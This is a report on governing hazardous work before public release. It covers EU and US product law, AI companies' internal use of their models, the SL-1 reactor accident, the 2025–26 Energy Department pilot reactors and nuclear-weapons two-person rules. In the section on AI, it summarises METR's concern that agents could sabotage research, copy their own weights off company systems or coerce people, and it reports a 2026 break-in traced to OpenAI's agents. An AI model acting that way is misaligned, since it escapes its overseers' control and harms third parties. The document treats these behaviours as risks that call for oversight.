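# Precedents for governing dangerous technologies before public release

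## Why some dangerous work is overseen before anything is sold

Pre-release oversight is the supervision of hazardous work before any product reaches a customer, including work that will never lead to a product. Governments apply it to drug and device trials, experimental reactors, nuclear weapons, pathogen laboratories, chemical research and technology with military uses. Bank supervisors apply a version of it to the models banks use internally. Different agencies built these arrangements at different times, often after something had gone wrong, and the arrangements share few terms. But all of them give someone other than the person doing the work a say before anything is sold.

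For most goods, by contrast, duties specific to the product mostly begin when a company offers it to someone else. For example, a company may invent, store and try out a new kettle with few such duties before then.

### Duties that begin at the market

European Union law has an explicit version of this pattern. According to European Commission (2024) slides on its product rules, a company makes a product available on the market when it supplies it for distribution, consumption or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. It places the product on the market the first time it does this. These definitions apply to each individual item, so every kettle in a production run has its own date of placing on the market. The Commission adds in its advice on energy-efficient products that each item must meet the requirements in force on that date.

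UK government guidance from before Britain left the EU set the threshold at an offer or agreement, made after manufacture, to transfer ownership, possession or some other right in the product. Payment was not required, and physical delivery could follow later.

On the traditional reading of EU product rules, a product that its maker keeps for its own use, such as a machine built for its own factory, has not been placed on the market. The law firm Cooley (2022) noted that the 2022 edition of the Blue Guide, the European Commission's handbook on product rules, keeps this reading, but also saw an apparent conflict with another position on the subject.

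*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) lists assumptions behind AI regulation that also fit product law in general. The law treats development and use as separate periods and assumes that risk comes from use by outsiders, so its duties begin when the product enters the market. These assumptions are roughly true for a toy. A loose part can choke a child only after a family has the toy at home, and a test shortly before the toys leave the warehouse catches the fault in time.

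The assumptions fail when a technology can cause harm without being sold. A chemist who makes a new compound may breathe it in before anyone buys it. A field trial of a new pesticide can kill plants and insects on the neighbour's land. A leak or theft from a freezer of ebolavirus samples can endanger the people nearby, even if the laboratory never sells anything. Market rules would apply too late to the compound and the pesticide, and would never apply to the freezer. Neighbours are also in a weaker position than consumers, because they cannot avoid the danger by declining to buy.

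Duties that begin at the research stage are the exception, partly because nobody knows much about the hazard before the first trial, so an authority has to judge on thin evidence. Many research projects also stay small or come to nothing, and a full product review for each would delay a lot of harmless work. Legislators have therefore seldom applied all of product law to research. They have mostly used four legal forms, which differ in what has to happen before the work may start.

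### Licence, registration, notice and research exemption

A licence is permission that an authority must grant before an activity may start. Under the US nuclear regulations in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), no one may manufacture, possess or use a reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, apart from a few listed exceptions. The list of acts is deliberately long and does not single out sale. Another part of the eCFR applies the same rule to special nuclear material, meaning plutonium and certain kinds of uranium, so even owning some without a licence is a breach.

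Registration is official approval that an organisation needs to hold or use a listed hazard, whatever its purpose. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), which surveys hazardous industries, describes how a US laboratory must obtain a certificate of registration from the Department of Health and Human Services before it can keep ebolavirus. Under registration the authority approves the holder, whereas a licence usually covers a particular facility or activity. To register, a university must show that it can keep the pathogen safely, but not that its experiments are worth doing.

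In its simplest form, a notice is a filing that lets work start after a set time unless the authority objects, whereas an applicant for a licence who hears nothing must keep waiting. Actual notice schemes vary in how far the authority's silence counts as permission. The usual US example is chemical law, under which anyone who intends to manufacture a new chemical for commercial purposes must first submit a notice to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

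A research exemption frees work done only for research from the ordinary duties of product law, usually on certain conditions. For example, a US manufacturer that makes a new chemical in small quantities solely for research does not have to notify the EPA, but it must assess the chemical's health risks and warn anyone who may come into contact with it.

The name a statute gives an approval is a poor guide to how it works. In US pesticide law, "registration" is the approval a company needs before it distributes or sells a product, which is ordinary market regulation. A company that wants to test an unregistered pesticide needs an "experimental use permit", which is in substance a licence. The company submits the results of earlier toxicity tests, including effects on plants and animals that the pesticide is not meant to kill, and the EPA decides whether to allow the test. It is more useful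 to ask whose decision is needed before the work can start, and what happens if nobody decides.

Stix and colleagues saw a common structure in the regimes for pathogens, chemicals and pesticides. The applicant must produce the evidence that the work is safe, and the permission restricts what the applicant may do, how much of a substance it may make or how many people it may expose. This is a fair description of those regimes, but it is weaker evidence about hazardous industry as a whole, because Stix and colleagues looked for cases in which regulators already supervise a product before release.

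### Five questions to put to any regime

The legal form determines how work begins. A regime with a strict licence can still be weak if nobody checks the site afterwards, and one that requires only notice can work well if the authority learns of trouble quickly. Five questions make it possible to compare regimes as different as a reactor licence and a bank's internal review.

1. What brings work into scope? The trigger may be a list of named hazards, a quantity, a purpose, or an act such as possession. Much depends on the choice. An organisation can describe its own purpose favourably, and a research exemption gives it a reason to do so. A list leaves less room for argument, but a hazard that nobody has thought to list escapes it.

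2. Who decides before it starts? A public agency may decide, or a committee inside the institution, or the people who want to do the work. The decider also needs enough knowledge to judge the proposal and enough distance to refuse it, and those two qualities do not always come together, because the people who know a new technology best are often the ones building it.

3. Who watches while it runs? An application describes an intention, and practice tends to drift away from it. Kwon and Casper cite nuclear facilities, where the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors on site with access to monitoring data in real time, and drug trials, where companies submit protocols and results to the Food and Drug Administration before and during testing. Other regimes rely on the holder's own records and an occasional visit.

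4. What do outsiders learn? A product on sale produces evidence whether its maker likes it or not, because users complain, researchers examine it, journalists write about it and competitors look for faults. Work that stays inside one organisation produces none of this, and outsiders know what the organisation tells them or what a rule obliges it to tell. There can be good reasons for secrecy as well, since a published inventory of dangerous materials is also useful to a thief.

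5. What follows a breach? The authority may stop the work, withdraw permission, fine the organisation or prosecute individuals, or it may do very little. The range of people within reach matters too. Under the rules on special nuclear material, those who knowingly supply a licence holder with parts or services may face enforcement action individually.

### Why the question now arises for AI

Companies that develop AI systems use them before they sell them, and sometimes without selling them. Stix and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making an AI system available for use only within the organisation that developed it. Kwon and Casper use nearly the same definition, and distinguish internal deployment from development by whether the system is already doing work for the company. OpenAI's GPT-4, for example, was available inside the company for six months before its public release.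 Staff can also use a different version from the one customers get. Developers often work with "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request because nobody has trained them to refuse, and they may connect an internal system to the company's own code and computers in ways that no customer's account allows.

Current figures, all from the companies themselves, suggest that AI companies use AI heavily in their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) put the median researcher's use of AI agents at $2,400 a day in October 2026. Anthropic stated in its filing for a stock-market listing that its model Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*.

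OpenAI calculated its figure at the list prices that outside customers pay, so it measures the volume of use and does not directly show what that use cost OpenAI or what it achieved. Anthropic's filing does not define a "contribution", which might be a line of code or a whole set of changes, as Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) noted. Anthropic also concedes in the filing that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics. Both companies sell the tools whose use they are reporting. The figures are good enough to establish that internal deployment is routine at both firms, but too uncertain for fine comparisons between them.

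Laws on AI cover such use only in part, and METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* makes a short case for paying closer attention to it. METR, an organisation outside the AI companies that evaluates their models, published the piece in January 2025, when the leading developers' safety policies centred on tests before public release. METR accepted that such tests suit cars, toys and medical devices, where the main risk falls on the consumer, and that they would suit AI if the danger came mostly from malicious customers or mass adoption. But it argued that a powerful model can also endanger people who never use it, and that a test just before release does little to reduce that risk.

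Theft is the simplest case. A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. The danger begins as soon as the weights exist and lasts for as long as they are poorly guarded. A company that withdraws a model from the public, or tells its own staff to stop using it, still has a file worth stealing. In this respect, a trained model is more like the freezer of samples than the toy.

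Employees may also misuse a model, out of conviction or for practical advantage, while hardly anyone outside the company knows that it exists. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little human direction, may pursue goals that nobody intended. METR's examples were agents that sabotage further AI research, copy their own weights to computers outside the company's control, or win human supporters by persuasion or coercion, and it thought such misbehaviour could occur even during training. In January 2025 this part of the argument rested on reasoning alone. It became less hypothetical in July 2026, after a break-in at another company, Hugging Face, that OpenAI traced to its own agents.

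Researchers who study dangerous pathogens and developers of nuclear technology must take strong security measures long before anyone uses the results. METR cited these precedents and wanted the same from developers of AI that could automate AI research or help to build advanced biological weapons. The argument depends on capability, because a weak model that leaks does little damage. It does not support supervising every chatbot that a firm tests on its staff.

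Companies have their own reasons to be careful, since they lose property if their model weights are stolen, and an agent that sabotages research harms its owner first. But these reasons leave out most of the losses to everyone else, as with the neighbour's land in the pesticide trial. Stix and colleagues add that reputation, a strong reason to make a public product safe, has less force for a system that the public never sees.

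METR regarded testing before release as necessary but insufficient. It also wanted developers to forecast what their next models would be able to do, test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest, secure the weights of one model before building a more powerful one, and monitor agents and employees inside the company. It asked them to publish how they make these decisions, and it wanted stronger protection for whistleblowers so that the public could trust what was published. It did not ask for full openness, because secrecy gives some protection against theft, and it compared this to how someone who finds a new software flaw and handles it responsibly does not announce it to everyone at once.

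## Experimental reactors since 1954 and the SL-1 accident

Until 1975 one American agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), built nuclear reactors, promoted them and judged whether they were safe. Congress had set it up after the Second World War to take over the wartime weapons programme. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies and universities to own reactors, and required the AEC both to license those reactors and to encourage the owners to build more. This was a form of self-regulation, in which the body that runs or promotes hazardous work also judges its safety.

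Congress wanted research reactors to be lightly regulated. Section 104(c) of the Act, which covers licences for research and development, allows the regulator to impose only the "minimum amount" of regulation that still protects public health, safety and national security, and requires it to leave room for widespread and varied research. A physics department with a small reactor could hardly cope with the paperwork of a power station. But for two decades the agency that decided how much regulation was the minimum was also the industry's chief sponsor.

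The AEC's own reactors needed no licence. The Atomic Energy Commission's *SL-1 Accident* (1961), written by a board it appointed to investigate an accident at one of these reactors, compares their oversight with that of licensed reactors. AEC staff had to review and inspect every licensed reactor. For most AEC-owned reactors, specialists in the Division of Licensing and Regulation reviewed a design only if the division in charge of the reactor asked them to. Directors usually asked when a reactor was new, but less often when they altered it later. Inspections of reactor operations also required an invitation.

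### The night of 3 January 1961

SL-1 (Stationary Low-Power Reactor No. 1) was one of the AEC's own reactors. Located at the National Reactor Testing Station in Idaho, it was the prototype of a small plant for remote military bases and produced 3 megawatts of heat. Argonne National Laboratory designed it and first brought it to criticality, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself, in August 1958. In February 1959 a contractor, Combustion Engineering, took over and ran it around the clock with military crews.

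Five control rods containing cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, controlled the reaction. Lowering the rods into the core stopped the reaction, and raising them let it start. On 23 December 1960 the operators shut the reactor down for maintenance. Workers took apart the mechanisms that drive the rods in order to place 44 measuring wires in the core, and the day shift had finished placing the wires by the afternoon of 3 January. Three military men came on shift at four o'clock to reassemble the mechanisms.

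At one stage of this work an operator had to lift a rod by hand. The training procedure limited the lift to four inches without giving a reason, and no mechanical stop enforced the limit. Tardiff (1962), an officer in the AEC's reactor division, reports in *Some Aspects of the WTR and SL-1 Accidents* that the investigators found that all the operators nevertheless knew the danger.

The alarm went off at 9:01 that evening. Rescuers found two of the men on the floor near the reactor, one of them still alive, in a radiation field of about 1,000 roentgens an hour. The station's emergency plan allowed a rescuer 100 roentgens to save a life, according to *The Aftermath*, a chapter of Idaho National Laboratory's history of the laboratory. Anyone who went in reached that limit in about six minutes. The surviving man died that night, bringing the number of deaths to three, the entire shift.

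The Board concluded in May 1961 that the most likely immediate cause was an unusually large and fast movement of the central rod. It estimated that someone would have had to raise the rod at least 16 inches to make the reactor critical, and another 6 to 8 inches, at about 24 inches a second, to produce a burst large enough to explain the damage. In a covering letter, the Board gave the distance as more than about 20 inches and the speed as close to the fastest a person could manage. Nobody had opened the reactor by then. When engineers later took it apart in a shielded laboratory, they found the central rod jammed in its sleeve 20 inches up, give or take half an inch.

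Tardiff also described the probable sequence. The burst heated the fuel plates to around their melting point, and the water between them flashed into steam. The steam threw the water above it against the lid of the vessel. The blow lifted the vessel far enough to shear off its pipes, and the vessel then dropped back roughly into place.

A single control rod was enough to start SL-1, a flaw that a better design would have avoided. The reactor had room for 59 fuel assemblies and nine rods, but its builders used only 40 assemblies and five rods because a compact core was cheaper to ship and install at a remote base. The small core gave the central rod an abnormally large effect on the reaction. Reviewers from outside the project approved the plant in February 1958, but the weakness remained.

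### What people knew beforehand

Another weakness developed while the reactor was running. The builders had welded strips containing boron to the fuel assemblies. Boron absorbs neutrons and burns away gradually, which compensates for the extra fuel a core needs to last for years. In 1959 inspectors noticed that the strips were bowing. In August 1960 they found large pieces missing, and the assemblies in the middle of the core had wedged so tightly that the men could hardly pull them out by hand. The loss of boron reduced the margin by which the control rods kept the reactor shut down.

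Engineers estimated that the core had lost nearly a fifth of its boron, although *SL-1 Reactor Accident on January 3, 1961* (1961), the report by the contractor, Combustion Engineering, calls such estimates unreliable. They ended the routine inspections because pulling out fuel knocked more boron loose. In November they added cadmium strips to restore part of the margin, then kept running the reactor.

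The rods were also sticking. When an operator releases a rod, it should fall into the core under its own weight. Combustion Engineering counted failures in about 2.5 per cent of such drops during the first 22 months of its operation, and in 13 per cent during the five weeks before the December shutdown. On 23 December, three of the five rods did not fall properly when the operators released them. Tardiff found problems in 84 of some 4,300 rod movements, or about 2 per cent, and 33 of the 84 came in the last two months.

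Hardly anyone with the power to stop the reactor knew how bad the control rods had become. Operators recorded the failures in the log, but the contractor's project manager and one of its senior nuclear managers told the Board that they had not known of any significant difficulty. AEC headquarters knew about the boron problem but had not treated it as serious, and it seems not to have known about the rods. The crews had been used to slightly irregular rods from the beginning and rarely filed a formal report. The Board judged that a prudent operator would not have kept the reactor running in this state without a thorough review.

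### How outside review stopped

The AEC's licensing staff and its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, had approved SL-1 for operation at up to 3 megawatts. After that design review, neither was assigned any further responsibility for the reactor. Tardiff found only one later review that was truly independent of the operators, done by a group from the contractor's head office when the contractor took over in 1959. Formal inspections continued, but they mostly covered radiation protection and ordinary industrial safety, and the teams included no reactor engineers. When AEC headquarters asked in 1959 whether its Idaho Operations Office was watching reactor safety, it accepted the office's assurance without checking.

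The Idaho office, which supervised the contractor, still had to get a review from the licensing staff if the reactor's design or operation changed significantly. In the second half of 1960 the office refused a proposal to raise the power to 8.5 megawatts, because radiation levels in routine operation would have been unacceptable. But it accepted 4.7 megawatts on the ground that this was not a significant change, so the licensing staff never reviewed it. The new level was more than 50 percent above the approved one. In their 1958 report, staff had also asked for a new account of the hazards before anyone ran the reactor above 3 megawatts.

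So the office responsible for the project also decided whether it needed outside review. Combustion Engineering reported that in November 1960, during the programme to reach 4.7 megawatts, the reactor came close to the limit of stable operation. Witnesses told the Board that the higher power and the added cadmium forced operators to draw the rods further out than before, into a part of the mechanism where the fit may have been tighter. This does not show that the higher power caused the accident, which happened while the reactor was shut down, but it does show how much an organisation can decide without outside review by calling a change insignificant.

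The same office and the Army's reactor staff wanted to learn how the plant would run with only military operators, so the contractor's supervisors did not cover routine night shifts. In late 1960 the contractor, Combustion Engineering, suggested that the growing development work might justify regular supervision, but the AEC decided against it. Combustion Engineering then asked for written confirmation of the arrangement in a letter of 29 November and had received no reply by 3 January.

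The Board listed "Routine technical audit, by persons independent of the operating organization" among the measures that might have prevented the accident. It thought that auditors who knew the defects in detail might have brought about a more cautious course. This view depended on the assumption that a crew member had pulled up the central rod.

### What the Board could not establish

The Board never found out why the rod moved. Its chairman warned in May 1961 that the cause might never be known, and the Board still had no explanation when it met again in March 1962, although it knew the rod's position by then. The investigators thought a man could hardly have lifted the rod so far and so fast by accident, unless it had stuck and then come free while one or more of the crew were pulling hard. However, the central rod had the best record of the five. According to Combustion Engineering, it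 had fallen properly 130 times in the six months before the shutdown and had hesitated only once.

The Board found no evidence of sabotage, a chemical explosion, or any departure by the crew from the prescribed procedure, and it absolved the military crew as a group. People have speculated ever since that one of the men pulled the rod out on purpose. Idaho National Laboratory considers this a question that the science available at the site could not answer.

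This limits what can be concluded from the accident. There is good evidence that a reactor with known and worsening defects stayed in service, and that nobody independent had the duty to examine it. It is less certain whether an auditor would have saved the three men. An audit might have led the AEC to shut the reactor down because of the boron and the rods, or to fit a mechanical stop. But if the rod came up for a reason unrelated to its condition, an audit that dealt only with sticking rods would have missed that cause.

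The inquiry was also self-regulation, since the AEC's general manager appointed the Board from the Idaho office and headquarters. The Board still traced responsibility from the contractor through the Idaho office and the reactor division up to the general manager, and it criticised the AEC for never making clear who had to keep checking a reactor's safety.

### A licensed reactor in trouble

On 3 April 1960, nine months before the SL-1 accident, part of the fuel melted in the Westinghouse Testing Reactor near Pittsburgh. Unlike SL-1, this reactor was privately owned and licensed. According to Tardiff, it was designed for 60 megawatts but originally licensed for 20. By spring 1960, Westinghouse had run it at up to 45.

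On the evening of the accident, the staff were reducing the flow of cooling water to study how boiling begins. The power suddenly dropped to 17 megawatts. The operators did not see this as a warning and pulled out control rods to bring the power back up. A fuel element had already failed, so the extra power made matters worse, and radiation alarms sounded within minutes. Nobody received an excessive dose, and the company later restarted the reactor.

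The exact cause remained uncertain here too. The AEC's licensing division blamed too little cooling, a faulty bond inside the fuel element, or both. Westinghouse then re-examined about 100 unused elements from the same batch and found dozens of defects.

The licence gave people outside the operating company a standing right to review and inspect the reactor, though those people still worked for the AEC. It did not stop the company from running a delicate experiment on poorly inspected fuel. The difference in casualties is also weak evidence for licensing, because a blocked cooling channel and a hand-lifted rod are different accidents, and two cases are too few to compare the two systems.

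### Reforms, and the split of 1974

At hearings held by Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in June 1961, AEC commissioner Robert Wilson said that future designs would not allow a reactor to go critical on the movement of one rod. He put much of the blame on the contractor, and he wanted independent groups to periodically appraise every reactor the AEC owned or licensed. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the AEC surveyed all 47 licensed reactors in the country and tightened some of their licences. It told the managers of its own reactors to review their shutdown margins, and it allowed maintenance only under fully qualified supervisors.

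Joe Hensheid, who supervised one of the test station's low-power facilities, recalled two-page procedures growing into thick books. Some reactors at the site stayed shut for two years while committees reviewed them, and he remembered those years without experiments as hard on everyone. Because the AEC owned the reactors and employed the people who ran them, it was able to impose all this within months, and it could have relaxed the new rules just as quickly.

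The structure lasted until Congress passed the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. By then many critics thought one agency could not credibly both promote and regulate nuclear power. The Act abolished the AEC and gave licensing and inspection to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which started work in 1975. Reactor development and nuclear weapons went to a separate agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

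After the split, the Energy Department kept the power to regulate its own reactors, which it has mostly used for research and weapons work, as NPR's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026) explains. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has provided outside oversight of the weapons complex since 1988. Congress put some of the Department's reactors under the NRC, including new demonstration reactors that supply a utility's grid or are used to show that a design is suitable for commercial use.

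### What a research reactor licence requires

A university or company that wants its own research reactor applies to the NRC, and section 104(c) still limits how heavily the NRC may regulate the reactor. Under its long-standing rules, the NRC grants a construction permit on the basis of a preliminary safety analysis and an operating licence after reviewing a final one. The licence sets the maximum power and comes with technical specifications, which are binding limits on matters such as the margin by which the control rods must hold the reactor shut down. The NRC also licenses each operator individually and inspects the reactor after it starts.

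These rules are stricter about the kind of decision that kept SL-1 away from its reviewers. A licence holder may still alter the plant or run a new experiment without asking the NRC, but only after checking the change against written criteria. Any increase above the licensed power, however small, needs the NRC's approval. The holder therefore makes the first judgement on many changes, as the Idaho office did in 1960, but must keep a record of how it reached that judgement for inspectors to read.

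### Test reactors without an NRC licence, 2025–2026

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14301, which told the Energy Department to approve at least three test reactors, with the goal of each reaching criticality by 4 July 2026. That August the Department picked 11 projects from ten companies for its Reactor Pilot Program. Each company pays all its own costs, from design to dismantling, according to The Vanguard USA's *Last Energy's Texas pilot reactor clears DOE safety analysis* (2026). In return, the company can build and run a test reactor under the Department's authorisation, without an NRC licence.

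Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go* (2026) lists five steps a company must complete before its reactor may start. The company signs a partnership agreement with the Department, then an agreement on how it will design for nuclear safety. It submits a preliminary safety analysis and later a final one. The last step is a readiness review.

This authorisation is in substance a licence, with the important difference that the Department grants it instead of the NRC. The President had set the Department a target and a deadline, and Seth Cohen, a Department lawyer, told company heads at a meeting in June 2025, "Our job is to make sure that the government is no longer a barrier." A "Concierge Team" whose members report directly to the Secretary of Energy helped company staff. The Department told NPR that the team had no authority over the safety reviewers, who included about a dozen experts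 on loan from the NRC.

Five reactors went critical under the Department's authorisation that summer. The first was Antares Nuclear's Mark-0, at Idaho National Laboratory on 4 June. The Department of Energy (2026) described the test as a zero-power demonstration, meaning that the chain reaction sustained itself but at too low a level to produce useful heat. Valar Atomics' Ward 250 followed on 18 June at a state-run site in Utah. According to the Department of Energy (2026), it was the first reactor the Department had authorised outside a national laboratory.

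Deployable Energy's Unity went critical in Idaho on 30 June under a successor scheme called the Nuclear Energy Launch Pad, and the Department of Energy (2026) declared that this met the President's goal. Aalo Atomics' Aalo-X was the fourth reactor to go critical, on 4 July, also in Idaho. Oklo's Groves reactor was the fifth, on 5 August, on private land in Lockhart, Texas (Department of Energy, *Office of Nuclear Energy Celebrates Fifth Advanced Reactor Criticality*, 2026).

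According to Freedom Bunker, the order was aimed at reactors outside the national laboratories, but three of the first four were inside one of them. The work still moved quickly. Kathryn Huff, who led the Department's nuclear energy office from 2022 to 2024, had told NPR that a research reactor usually takes at least two years to build, and she called the timetable more than aggressive.

### Safety orders rewritten out of view

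Part of that speed came from new rules. The Department governs its reactors partly through federal regulations, which it can change only after public notice and comment, and partly through internal "orders", which it can change on its own. During the autumn and winter of 2025 it rewrote more than a dozen orders for the pilot programme and shared them with the companies but not the public. NPR obtained copies and reported in January 2026 that, by its count, the Department had cut over 750 pages, about two-thirds of the total.

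The Department replaced seven security directives, totaling more than 500 pages, with one 23-page order that omits the detailed requirements on firearms training, emergency drills and guards' working hours. It dropped the rule that each critical safety system must have a designated engineer who understands it. It raised the worker radiation dose that triggers an official accident investigation. It also replaced a ban on discharging radioactivity into most public sewers, which had listed exceptions, with wording that operators "should" avoid such discharges.

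The Department also removed the principle "as low as reasonably achievable", under which operators must keep doses below the legal limit wherever they reasonably can. Huff told NPR that many in the industry find the principle onerous and that it deserves a fresh look. Emily Caffrey, a health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, agreed that it had cost the industry money but did not think it had been a great problem. The timing of the change is harder to defend, because the principle began to disappear from the orders in August 2025 and the Energy Secretary did not approve its removal until a memo of January 2026.

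The Department said in its defence that it had cut needless burdens without reducing safety, and that the companies had seen early copies as part of an "iterative effort" to develop the rules. But the copies NPR saw were marked "Approved" on their covers and had no sign that they were drafts. NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026) reported that in February the Department told NPR, which had filed a records request, that the orders were now on a public website. The Department's decision to publish the orders makes it hard to see why they had been kept secret.

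### The case for the programme and the case against

Supporters argue that the programme restores a missing stage of development. Breakthrough Journal's *From Paper to Real-Life Reactors* (2026) points out that other complex technologies go through prototypes, while nuclear developers have often tried to go straight from paper designs to full-scale commercial plants. Unsolved problems then turn up when they are most expensive to fix. A small test reactor lets a company find its mistakes while the stakes are low. The Department adds that any commercial version will still need an NRC licence, so on this view the public loses no protection when the reactor goes on sale.

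The strongest point in this argument is that the stakes are low, at least for the tests so far. A reactor that has run only at zero power contains few of the radioactive products that make an accident dangerous to neighbours. Section 104(c) rests on much the same reasoning, that a regulator should require less of a small experiment than of a power station.

Critics reply that the Department has removed protections that kept accidents rare. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, is particularly worried about security because several designs use more highly enriched uranium, which is more attractive to thieves. Tison Campbell, a former NRC lawyer, worries that companies following the loosened orders could break environmental laws that have not changed. Huff thinks the secrecy may do the most damage, because public distrust has held nuclear power back before.

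Former NRC chairman Christopher Hanson doubted that the cuts would even simplify the reviews, because detailed rules had told contractors how to comply. The companies met the July goal, which weakens the doubts about speed. Without a comparison group, no one can tell how much the shorter orders contributed.

The successful start-ups are weaker evidence about safety. SL-1 also started without trouble, and it completed a 500-hour run at full power in its first year. Its boron strips and rods failed gradually, and the fatal mistake happened during maintenance after more than two years of service. A few hours at zero power cannot reveal problems like these, or show whether the Department would learn of them in time.

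The Department may run tests without an NRC licence, but since 1974 a new reactor used to show that a design is suitable for commercial use has needed one. The Department presents the pilot reactors as tests that will inform later licensing. However, Last Energy's pilot plant in Texas uses the same full-scale core as the reactor the company intends to sell. Whether a reactor counts as a test or a commercial demonstration depends largely on how the company and the Department describe the work, and both have reason to call it a test.

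Companies can now use the results of these tests to help obtain a commercial licence. On 22 October 2026 the NRC finalised a rule that lets applicants use analyses and test data from demonstrations under the Energy Department or the Department of War (Patel, 2026, *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data*). This fits the prototype argument, since regulators learn little from a test they must ignore. But the independence of the commercial review will depend on how closely NRC staff re-examine work that the Department has already accepted under its shortened orders.

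The next step is to run reactors at real power. In late October the Department approved a safety analysis for Radiant's 1-megawatt Kaleidos, the first analysis in the programme to cover operation at full power. Radiant said on 19 November that the readiness review was under way. Freedom Bunker reports that the company plans the equivalent of 60 days at full power. Antares has taken Mark-0 apart to make room for a successor, which it intends to run for six months in 2027.

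## Two-person control and personnel reliability for nuclear weapons since the 1960s

The rules for handling American nuclear weapons account for deliberate harm by an insider, which some people suspect happened at SL-1. The people who guard, repair and launch a weapon could also damage it, steal it or try to set it off, and no outside inspector watches them work. The armed forces hold their weapons without a licence and keep most of the work secret. They rely heavily on rules that nobody may be alone with a weapon and that commanders must keep judging whether everyone with access is still fit to have it.

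The encyclopedia entry *Nuclear War, Prevention of Accidental* dates the first of these rules, the "two-man rule", to the late 1950s. By then the United States had stationed nuclear weapons around the world, and the military had gained more control over them for flexibility. Civilian officials wanted to make unauthorised use harder, and the rule required two people to act at the same time.

The Pentagon ordered strict screening of nuclear weapons personnel in November 1962, according to *Defense Department Orders Precautions* from Realtime1960s, a day-by-day digest of 1960s news. Officials confirmed at the time that in 1958 a sergeant who maintained such weapons had threatened to fire a pistol at a nuclear bomb in a suicide attempt. His supervisors talked him out of it.

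### Who counts as a second person

Two-person control offers little protection if the second person does not understand the work. An older U.S. Air Force instruction therefore requires each member of a two-person team to be certified under the personnel reliability program, know the task's safety and security requirements, have completed nuclear training, and be assigned to the task. Each member must also be able to promptly detect a wrong act or an unauthorised procedure, so a guard who cannot tell a correct step from a wrong one does not qualify as a technician's second person.

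The Air Force enforces the rule through "no-lone zones", areas where nobody may be alone. A violation occurs when a lone person in such a zone has the opportunity to tamper with or damage a weapon, its delivery system or a certified critical component, even if there is no evidence that the person touched anything.

The Department of Energy, whose contractors build and dismantle the weapons, wrote a similar order for its sites. It requires at least two qualified people during every operation that gives access to a nuclear explosive, and both must be in a position to see a mistake. The order covers any area that holds a complete explosive or its main parts, such as the pit, the metal core where the nuclear reaction begins, and managers can add others.

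Engineers built the two-person rule into launch equipment. In missile silos, two keys sit too far apart for one person to turn both in the short time allowed (President and the Bomb, *Two-man rule*). *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (Abrams, 1991) described a further safeguard, in which four officers in two separate launch centres had to decide to launch, and any other centre in the squadron could send a command to stop them.

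A Department of Defense directive bars anyone with "Sigma 14" access from the two-person teams that can reach a weapon. Sigma 14 covers information about how someone might defeat a weapon's protections against deliberate unauthorised use, so the directive separates that knowledge from physical access. The Pentagon also forbids pairing two people who hold only interim certificates.

### The reliability program step by step

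The personnel reliability program determines who may join a two-person team. Its current rules are in the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), a manual last amended in 2022. The Air Force's own version (2024) adds supplementary rules.

Commanders first designate the posts that require certification. They must keep these as few as the mission allows and review the list every year. A critical post combines access to weapons with technical knowledge of them, as with a missile crew member or a technician who modifies weapons. A controlled post gives access without that knowledge, as with a crane operator or a guard in a weapons convoy. Clerks and cooks without access do not need certification.

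Next, a certifying official, generally the unit commander, screens the candidate. Critical posts require eligibility for Top Secret information, and controlled posts require eligibility for Secret. Medical staff review the candidate's health records, and a doctor examines the candidate if the records are inadequate. The official reads the personnel file and interviews the candidate in person. The manual's criteria include sound judgement, emotional stability, allegiance to the United States and a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty. Candidates also take drug tests.

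Members stay certified only as long as their commander has confidence in them. They must report anything that might affect their own reliability or a colleague's, and they agree to let officials see their medical, police and credit records. Investigators repeat the background check every five years. If a member has gone unobserved for a period, the official must cover the gap with another interview, a drug test or a call to an employer.

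When doubt arises about a member, the official can suspend them for up to three months, and can extend this in three-month steps to a year. Suspension takes the person off nuclear duty without starting removal from the program, called decertification. For decertification, the official must give written reasons within 15 working days, and a senior reviewing official examines every case. Decertification is mandatory on some grounds. ClearanceJobs (2025), a news site for people with security clearances, lists among them drug trafficking, a diagnosis of severe substance use disorder, any past use of a drug that could cause flashbacks, and loss of the security clearance. The head of the service or agency may later reinstate someone if the reason for removal no longer applies.

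An earlier Department of Defense (2012) instruction stated that decertification was neither a punishment nor a basis for one. This matters because the program depends on people reporting themselves and their friends. But colleagues know that a missile officer who loses certification also loses the job, at least for a time.

The Energy Department runs a parallel program for its own staff and contractors, the Human Reliability Program, which it formed in 2004 by combining two older schemes. The department's *Human Reliability Program* (2018) amended the program. It covers posts with unescorted access to certain nuclear materials and explosive devices. Laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens later began using a less intrusive form of clearance.

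Both programs are largely self-regulation. The Pentagon's manual makes the commander "exclusively accountable" for judging fitness, but the commander also needs enough certified people to do the work. Abrams noted that a commander who enforces the rules strictly can lose scarce staff and damage morale. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency oversees inspections, but it is also part of the Defense Department.

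### How many people the program removed

Abrams collected the Pentagon's official counts for every year from 1975 to 1990. The table shows selected years.

| Year | Enrolled | Decertified | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 119,625 | 5,128 | 4.3% |
| 1978 | 116,253 | 5,797 | 5.0% |
| 1983 | 104,772 | 5,085 | 4.9% |
| 1984 | 103,832 | 3,766 | 3.6% |
| 1987 | 94,321 | 2,524 | 2.7% |
| 1990 | 66,510 | 1,900 | 2.9% |

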